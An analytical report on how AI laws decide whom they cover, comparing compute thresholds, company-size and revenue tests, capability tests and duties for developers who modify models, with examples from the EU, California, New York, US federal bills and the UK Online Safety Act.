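"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148). More models are expected to cross each threshold every year than the year before. If the threshold were instead set at one tenth of the largest training run so far, the number of new models above it would stay stable, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 a year (6 to 35).

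These are counts of models, so the number of companies with duties would be smaller. Some of the models might also fall outside EU law because nobody offers them in Europe. But a law might also cover companies that modify a large model, and the forecast leaves out modified versions. It probably undercounts smaller models too, since Epoch AI's database includes only those notable for reasons such as high cost, many users or record performance.

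Epoch AI's forecast uses the same database and a similar approach. Its median is around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Epoch AI counts each training run only once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built from V3, count as one model. A law that treated each released version separately would cover more models.

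The counts behind these forecasts date from spring 2025. Epoch AI then knew of at least 324 public models above 10²³ FLOP, of which 156 were notable, about 30 above 10²⁵, and 2 above 10²⁶. Hugging Face hosted nearly 2 million public models at the time, so even the EU's lowest threshold covered a tiny fraction of the models in circulation, not counting modified copies of the large ones.

By April 2026, some people were already complaining that the 10²⁵ threshold covered too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

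The forecasts for 10²⁶ may prove too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, points to Anthropic's disclosure in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less, including training after the first stage. A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models could still have used more. One company is weak evidence about the whole industry, but the disclosure means that, in California, Anthropic could release a highly capable model without having to publish the transparency report required of a developer that used more compute to train a worse one.

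### How a fixed threshold fails

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a compute threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers could break the first condition by spreading a training run over many small clusters. The run would still need as much compute in total, so this concern applies mostly to well-funded developers with something to hide. The second condition is the one that matters for small developers, and it is already failing in several ways.

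Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose an ability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year. It will need 10²⁴ FLOP after about 2.1 years and 10²³ after 4.2. The chips for the final training run would then cost $140,000 instead of $14 million, even if chip prices stayed the same. A model trained to have this ability today would be subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules, but one trained in a few years would be exempt unless the Commission designated it individually.

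The threefold rate is close to the usual estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving implies that a tenfold drop takes 1.4 to 3.9 years.

Progress may have sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predicted code they had not seen in training. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. These rates don't measure efficiency alone, because a company can also reduce the error by using more compute. But the speedup makes an estimate based on older models look less reliable. If efficiency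 improved sixfold a year, the tenfold drop would take only about 15 months.

The compute used in the biggest training runs grows by a factor of four or five a year, according to Kumar and Manning. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time. Meanwhile, models below the threshold gain abilities that once required a model above it. Raising the threshold would solve the first problem but worsen the second.

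Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can bring an ability below the threshold before general progress does. It takes little compute. If DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples from 2025 averaged 5,000 tokens each, they held 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's lower threshold. Even with its earlier training included, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model stays below 10²⁵ FLOP.

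Counting compute from earlier steps doesn't help much. The Commission's guidelines include the compute a provider spends generating synthetic training data. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating those 4 billion tokens with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, would add only 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nearly all the compute behind the examples went into training R1 itself. A law could add that to the new model's total, but then a student who fine-tuned a tiny model on a chatbot's answers might appear to have carried out a frontier training run.

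The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This threshold would have excluded harmless models that were cheap to distill, but also almost every small developer that a rule on distillation might be meant to reach.

A developer can improve a model's answers without more training by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and choosing the best result. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 200 times as much, but its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute thresholds and found that none attached duties to inference, the computing done when a model is used. A small developer can therefore get better results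 from an exempt model by paying for more computing time, although the model must be capable of using that time well.

Some specialised hazards come from models that take very little compute to train. The first version of the image model Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. This is half the EU's lower threshold. An app maker can use a model of this size to build a tool that digitally undresses people in photos. Biological tools can be even smaller. ProteinMPNN, a widely used program for designing proteins, has fewer than 2 million parameters.

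### Lower and relative thresholds

Lowering the threshold would counteract efficiency gains for a while. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which contain specific thresholds. Two of the four would require licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷. The strictest, by Scher, would regulate training from 10²² FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁴. It would also regulate any cluster of 16 or more H100 chips.

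A run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000 at the rental price used above, and 16 such chips could finish it in 18 days. Many universities and small companies could afford that for harmless work. The proposal is meant to restrict advanced AI development worldwide, and it suits that purpose better than it suits ordinary regulation of small developers. Someone modifying a model can still remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of 10²² FLOP.

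Even much higher thresholds attract objections on behalf of small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, arguing that it would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while the largest companies could absorb the cost. He said leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much.

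Sacks's concern is reasonable for start-ups that train their own large models, since a company with $50 million could plausibly pass 10²⁵ FLOP and still have few lawyers. But the threshold would exclude almost all of the long tail, because a final run of that size costs about $14 million in chips alone. Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the comparison with 10²⁷. If highly capable models need no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less excessive than Sacks suggests.

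A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable as the industry grows. Kumar and Manning's version, set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, would cover roughly 15 new models a year. However, a developer could not always tell in advance whether it would be covered, because that would depend on how much compute its rivals had used, which they may keep secret.

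This fits badly with the criteria in California's law. The California Department of Technology explains that its recommendations must consider whether developers can know before training that a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a new figure once a year. The EU already has a way to do this, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can revise the Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law.

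For small developers, a relative threshold would be even more lenient than a fixed one. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year. In the 2.1 years it takes for the compute needed to produce a given ability to fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a relative threshold that started at 10²⁵ would rise to about 2.3 × 10²⁶. A developer could then produce that ability with less than 1/200 of the compute that triggers any duty. That may be acceptable in a law about new and unfamiliar dangers, but it does nothing about a known danger that now takes much less compute to produce.

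### Capability tests

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. In principle, this solves both the efficiency and distillation problems, because a model that can help design a pathogen would fail the test regardless of how its developer made it.

The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. The Commission can consider benchmark results, the model's size and training data, and the number of users. It can therefore deal with an unusually efficient model case by case, but it could hardly use this procedure for thousands of obscure models.

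Leading companies have recently discussed a simpler measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on this loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but warned of drawbacks. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

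Pretraining loss does not reflect later-stage training, which is a serious omission for small developers because many of them do only that kind of training. A developer who gives an existing model a dangerous skill would leave its original pretraining loss unchanged. Companies also measure loss on different text. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so an outside developer cannot place a model on the same scale.

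Direct tests for dangerous abilities avoid this difficulty but have others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that they cannot address kinds of failure nobody has thought of. A developer also learns the result only after paying for the training. And there are too many models to test. Even at a hypothetical $1,000 each, testing the 3 million public models on Hugging Face would cost $3 billion, mostly to confirm that unused models are harmless.

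The usual approach is to use compute as a first filter and test only models above a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* supports keeping compute thresholds for this purpose. The filter makes testing affordable, but it excludes the small models for which a capability test would improve on a compute threshold. To reach them, a regulator needs some other reason to select a model, such as a complaint, wide use or the kind of data used to train it.

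### Thresholds for biological models

Biden's 2023 executive order set different compute thresholds for different kinds of training data. Developers had to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if the model was trained primarily on biological sequences.

Such a threshold would cover the largest biological models. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute, by the formula above, was about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22 times the threshold. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Tools the size of ProteinMPNN would be far below the threshold, whatever their potential for misuse.

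Restricting the rule to biology would let a legislature set the compute threshold a thousand times lower without covering the makers of chatbots and image generators. But within biology, compute is a poor way to tell dangerous tools from safe ones. A threshold low enough to cover every small design tool would also cover much routine medical research. A list of hazardous functions, such as predicting which mutations help a virus evade immunity, would be more accurate, but someone would have to keep it up to date, and developers might not recognise that their tool performs a listed function.

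A threshold that includes harmless developers matters less if it requires little of them. The 2023 order required companies to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. A university group could describe a model and its training data in a few pages, but an external audit might cost more than the training did. A low threshold is therefore much easier to justify for a short report than for the duties the EU imposes on developers of models with systemic risk.

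## Thresholds based on company size, and lighter duties for small firms

A compute threshold applies to a model regardless of what its developer can afford. Some legislatures have therefore added tests of company size, so that the most expensive duties fall only on firms with the money and staff to carry them out.

Revenue is a popular test of size because companies already calculate it for their accounts. It fails when a company gives its tool away, and a new product can spread widely before it earns much. Spending on AI development rises earlier, often years before a start-up sells anything, but accountants have no standard definition of it. Labour law often uses staff numbers, which are a poor guide to how widely software is used. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014, WhatsApp had 55 employees, about $10 million in annual revenue and 450 million users. A test based on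 users would have covered WhatsApp, but it would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot see who runs the copies.

### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, combines a compute test with a revenue test. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the obligations apply only to large frontier developers. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A conglomerate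 therefore can't avoid the revenue test by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a basic transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from internal use |
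| Has not | No duties | No duties |

A developer that meets only the compute test has few duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it must report facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. Apart from whistleblower protections, the Act does little to enforce smaller developers' duties.

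Even this smaller group contains no small developers in the ordinary sense, since renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. A typical member would be a start-up with rich investors and few customers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally used a different test to decide which companies it covered. According to JD Supra, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It exempted accredited colleges doing academic research. Hochul had agreed to sign only if the Act was changed, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

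The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up that spent $150 million on training and earned $20 million would have counted as large under the December text, but not under the amended one. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

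New York's law now closely resembles California's. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but only large ones need a safety framework. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes the powers of that office and the attorney general as applying to large frontier developers.

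Neither state's law covers the makers of ordinary apps, however much they earn. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models or builds applications on them.

### Where federal bills would draw the line

Members of Congress have changed the proposed federal revenue threshold several times. A June 2026 draft defined large frontier developers by the same $500 million in revenue as the state laws, ArcaMax reported. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft also set a minimum revenue for ordinary frontier developers, which the state laws do not. A company with no sales would therefore have had no duties under the draft, however large its model.

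In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which added spending to the test. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Company test, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | None (only the 10²⁶ FLOP test) | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
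| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

A frontier-model laboratory that had earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion over three years would count as large under the July bill but not in California or New York. The bill would also have shortened the delay in the states' test by recalculating the totals every month. In California, a company whose sales take off in January counts as large only from the following January.

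The July test still left a gap, because a company had to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to leave the lowest tier. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year while planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A company without revenue could spend any amount and stay in the lowest tier. The bill did, however, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

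The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to produce a dangerous ability with a tenth of the compute and fell below the compute threshold, only Congress could bring them back under the law.

Trahan has since revised the bill, so the July figures may no longer apply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, with the power to block dangerous ones, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. None would override stronger state laws. The July bill would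 have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind on AI developers, so the states' $500 million threshold now looks more likely to last. Because all three bills concern the most advanced models, they would probably not affect the many small developers.

### Arguments for and against company lines

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argues for thresholds based on revenue instead of compute, because a company that spends heavily on training cannot necessarily afford other costs. A start-up may put most of its capital into one training run and have little left for lawyers. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers smaller companies every year. The firm argues that a revenue threshold would exempt a company until customers pay it enough to cover the cost of compliance, and would make it harder for established companies to use regulation against new rivals.

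The firm profits when start-ups grow, so it has a direct financial interest in exempting them. In July 2025 it led a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab, which had not yet released a product. A revenue threshold would have exempted Thinking Machines from the heavier duties, although the company could easily have paid to meet them. The argument fits a company with ten staff and a bank loan much better, but such a company would not use anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP.

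Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, make a different case for thresholds based on the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They separate which developers a law covers from what it regulates. A law could use a compute threshold to decide which developers to cover and then regulate the whole company, as SB 53 partly does. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base coverage on a feature of the company too, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

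Supporters of thresholds based on company size argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole. It may use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, or fail to protect the model's weights from theft. A rule attached to each released model can miss both problems. Such a rule also depends on technical details that change quickly, such as how much compute developers use for training and how much for reasoning when the model is in use. A company's total spending is less sensitive to these shifts because the company pays for the compute either way.

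The argument for regulating the developer as an organisation is persuasive for the largest laboratories, whose safety depends on security and internal procedures. It is little help with small developers, because a two-person app maker has hardly any organisation to regulate and almost all the danger comes from its product.

Thresholds based on company size also track risk poorly when a tool is free, new or made by very few people, because revenue is then a very poor guide to what the tool can do. A university group that publishes a biological design tool earns nothing from it. Stable Diffusion's weights were free to download. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of only about $28 million in 2022, the year it finished training GPT-4 and launched ChatGPT.

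Expected harm depends on two things that size lines tend to confuse:

expected harm = number of users × average harm per user

A service with 10 million users that seriously harms one in 100,000 of them harms 100 people, as many as a service with 10,000 users that seriously harms one in 100. Revenue and user numbers help indicate how many people a service could harm, but not how likely it is to harm each of them. They are reasonable tests when products are similar, but a poor way to find a small product built for abuse.

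### The UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search engines and services on which users share content with each other. All of them, more than 100,000 by official estimates, have basic duties to deal with illegal content and protect children. "Categorised" services have further duties, such as publishing transparency reports and giving adults more control over what they see.

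Parliament debated whether a service had to be large to fall into Category 1, which has the most duties. The original bill would have required the government to base the threshold on both the number of users and the service's features. Campaigners worried about small forums that encouraged suicide or spread extremist material. In July 2023 the House of Lords backed an amendment by Baroness Morgan, a former culture secretary, that let ministers base a threshold on features alone, and the government later accepted the principle.

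Ministers did not use the new power. Ofcom, the regulator, advised them to keep user numbers in every test, reasoning that content spreads further and faster on large services with recommendation systems. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, accepted the advice in December 2024. Suicide-prevention charities and online safety groups objected that this ignored what Parliament had decided. The government replied that small services still had to meet the basic duties. By then, Ofcom had set up a team to supervise the small but risky ones.

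The resulting lines combine size with features:

- Category 1 covers a service with more than 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content. The line drops to 7 million if users can also forward or share other people's posts.
- Category 2A covers most search engines with more than 7 million monthly UK users.
- Category 2B covers services with more than 3 million monthly UK users and private messaging.

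The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, challenged the Category 1 threshold in court. It feared that duties designed for social media would force it to verify the identities of volunteer editors. The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025, but warned that the ruling did not allow the government or Ofcom to seriously impede Wikipedia's work. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* says the case delayed Ofcom's decisions, which lawyers had expected in summer 2025. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told Ofcom of her "deep disappointment" at the delays.

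Ofcom published the register on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*), almost three years after the Act became law. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* has 11 entries in Category 1, 4 in Category 2A and 24 in Category 2B. That is 39 in total, or roughly one for every 2,500 regulated services. Ofcom was still consulting on many of the extra duties when it published the list.

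The register shows that a test based on user numbers can be both too broad and too narrow. Category 2B includes Autotrader, Uber Eats and Mumsnet, a parenting forum run by a fairly small company. No forum with a few thousand users can appear in any category, whatever its members post. The tests also consider a service's features, which helped Wikipedia. Its placing implies that it has between 25.5 and 34 million monthly UK users, and it would be in Category 1 if Ofcom had found that it let users forward or share each other's content in the relevant sense. Instead, it is on a separate list of "emerging" services, which have no extra duties.

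AI products are also hard to fit into the categories. OpenAI has the extra duties for ChatGPT's search function, but Ofcom notes that this does not settle whether those duties apply to the rest of the chatbot.

The UK's Online Safety Act does better than a law that simply exempts small firms, because its basic duties apply to services of every size. Ofcom can act against a tiny service that hosts illegal material, and has done so. An AI law modelled on the Act would impose a few duties on everyone whose product could cause a particular harm, and would also require reports and audits from the biggest companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have only the tier for the biggest companies.

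### What compliance costs small firms

Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed. A firm has to read the law, set up a procedure and write the required documents whether it has a hundred customers or a million, so these costs take a larger share of a small firm's income.

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system, which is about €170,000. Checking that the system complied would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these would increase the system's cost by 5.3% to 8.5%. The figures cover only high-risk systems, so they are of little use for estimating the cost to someone who makes an ordinary chatbot or image app.

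The estimates also listed the largest item, a quality management system, separately. A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, found that a firm without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company with ten high-risk products could spread the set-up cost across them, at €19,300 to €33,000 each, but for a start-up with one product, the system could cost more than the product itself. Firms in industries such as medical devices often have a system already, and the Act lets very small firms use a simplified one, so fewer firms face the full cost than critics of the Act sometimes suggest.

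Better evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, because researchers could measure what happened afterwards. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove about a third of the apps out of the store and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and some may have misused personal data, so losing them was not entirely harmful. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which would have succeeded.

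Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022). Companies more exposed to the GDPR through sales to the EU saw profits fall by about 8% and sales by 2%. Small technology companies suffered most, while the researchers found no significant effect on the largest ones.

Small suppliers can also lose business when customers try to reduce their own legal risk. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 popular websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers and keep Google. An exemption would not fully protect a small AI developer from this, since a bank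 worried about its own duties might still prefer to buy from a large developer.

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, so its effects are a poor guide to what SB 53 will cost. They are more relevant to a proposal that would impose general paperwork on every AI developer. The GDPR exempts firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, but only if they handle data occasionally. Hardly any business with regular customers or staff meets that condition, so an exemption like this saves small firms very little money.

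### Firms that stay just under a line

A size threshold can also discourage growth. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied this effect in France in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for collective dismissals.

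Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In the French data it dropped sharply at 50 employees. In one year there were about 400 manufacturing firms with 49 employees and only about 160 with 50. The economists used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and a model in which better managers run larger companies. Some managers who would otherwise have employed slightly more than 50 people stayed at 49 to avoid the rules. From the number who did so, the economists calculated that the rules were as costly as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely, and found that small firms gained from the rules while workers lost.

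Some of that drop may come from how firms report their size. Claire-Lise Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, writing for France's statistical office in 2010, found a much smaller drop at 50 employees in payroll data than in the headcounts firms reported for tax. A regulator who relies on companies' own figures should expect some of those near a threshold to understate their size slightly.

Bunching is probably a smaller problem for AI revenue lines. Suppose the duties of a large frontier developer cost F = $5 million a year, and a company keeps m = 20% of each extra dollar of revenue. Crossing the $500 million line pays off once revenue R satisfies:

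(R − $500 million) × m > F

That gives R > $525 million. A company growing at 5% a year would take about a year to go from $500 million to $525 million, so it might well limit its growth to stay below the threshold. A company that triples its revenue each year would cover that range in about 16 days, so it would have little reason to slow down, and the rule on affiliates would stop it from splitting in two. The incentive is much stronger for slow-growing firms near a low threshold, where the fixed cost is large compared with their income.

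### Lighter duties in place of exemption

A law can make a size threshold less abrupt by keeping a duty for small firms but lowering the cost of complying. The EU AI Act does this for small and medium-sized enterprises, meaning firms with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or assets of at most €43 million.

For most breaches of the Act's rules on AI systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, so a firm with turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The lower cap prevents one fine from destroying an honest firm, but it also weakens the deterrent for a dishonest firm that makes €500,000 from a harmful app. The original Act did not extend the lower cap to fines on small providers of general-purpose models.

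Small firms may also submit simplified technical documents. A short standard form can save them substantial money, because an inexperienced firm often pays a consultant to find out what a regulator expects. The form does not reduce the testing a firm must do before filling it in.

The EU extended this treatment to larger companies through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a revision of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the revision to 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the Omnibus created a category of "small mid-cap" companies and gave them simplified documents, lower caps on fines and priority access to supervised trials. The Commission usually defines a small mid-cap as a firm that is too large to be a small or medium-sized enterprise but has fewer than 750 staff, with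 turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the lower cap reduces the maximum fine for most breaches from €15 million to €3 million.

The smallest firms got less from this part of the Omnibus, since they already had these concessions. They benefit more from the delay to the high-risk rules and from narrower definitions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI used only for convenience or performance no longer counts as a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people. A small firm whose software only makes a machine easier to use may therefore avoid the high-risk rules. ACT, a trade association for small developers that has received much of its funding from Apple, welcomed the Omnibus in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) for addressing several of its members' concerns.

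The Omnibus also gave national authorities an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The EU's AI Office may also create a sandbox for some systems, with priority for start-ups and other smaller companies. During a sandbox trial, a firm that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

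Regulatory sandboxes can help the firms that get in. The UK's financial regulator opened one in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, compared firms that had entered it with similar firms that had not, including some that joined later. Entry was associated with a 15% increase in the capital a firm raised over the next two years. But the regulator chose the participants, so part of the difference may be because they were already more promising.

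Sandbox places are scarce because each trial takes officials' time. The British regulator accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied to its first round, of which 18 tested a product. Even a hundred sandboxes of that size would hold only a few thousand firms at once. Sandboxes also attract developers who want a regulator's attention, and the maker of an abusive app is unlikely to apply.

A safe harbour can cover far more developers, because it protects anyone who takes specified precautions, without requiring a place on a programme. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a developer accused of a breach a defence if it found the problem through its own testing or substantially followed a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. The state's attorney general must also give a developer 60 days to fix a violation before suing. This helps firms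 that make honest mistakes, but it also means that someone who builds a harmful tool can earn money from it until the attorney general notices, then take it down within the 60 days and pay no penalty under that law.

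## Rules for developers who modify someone else's model

Most AI safety laws place duties on the company that trains a model. That company can test the model before release and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who gets a copy of the weights can modify the model. Cheap fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Rules on the original developer may protect people only until someone else modifies the model.

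Modifications can also make a model more capable. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have the same effect as cheap improvements made after training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that most of these techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

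Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, concede that confirmed cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce. News reports describe what people did with an AI tool but rarely establish whether anyone had modified its model. The case for new rules therefore rests more on experiments than on recorded harm. Deepfakes are the most likely exception, since some plausibly came from modified image models.

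### Duties on the modifier

A law could directly regulate developers who modify a model. Williams and colleagues list six kinds of duty: registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation, testing the modified model, adding safeguards, reporting incidents, and adopting internal policies, for example on copyright. The work required could be proportionate to the change. A developer who adapts a chatbot for dental clinics might only have to add a page to the original documentation, or show that the original safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

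Aviation regulators already have rules for companies that modify someone else's product. In the US and the EU, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and to get one it must test how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes receive less scrutiny. But aircraft are much easier to police than AI models, because each aircraft has an owner, a registration number and a maintenance record, while anyone can copy a modified model in minutes and publish it under a false name.

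Placing duties directly on developers who modify models would let a regulator act against the person who made a dangerous change, and honest developers would know what they had to do. The main difficulty is the number of people involved. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. If the duties were expensive to meet, some small developers would leave the market, and others would ignore the law because they expected nobody to enforce it.

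Developers who modify a model may also lack the information they need to comply with the law. Someone who fine-tunes a model through a company's online service never sees the weights, and may not notice that a safeguard has stopped working.

### Which changes should trigger a duty

A law on developers who modify models needs a test that separates a few risky changes from thousands of harmless ones. Ideally, the test would track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and exempt most developers. Williams and colleagues examine more than a dozen candidate tests and find a weakness in each. The table lists the main candidates.

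| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's size | Revenue or staff above a set number | Poor guide to risk |
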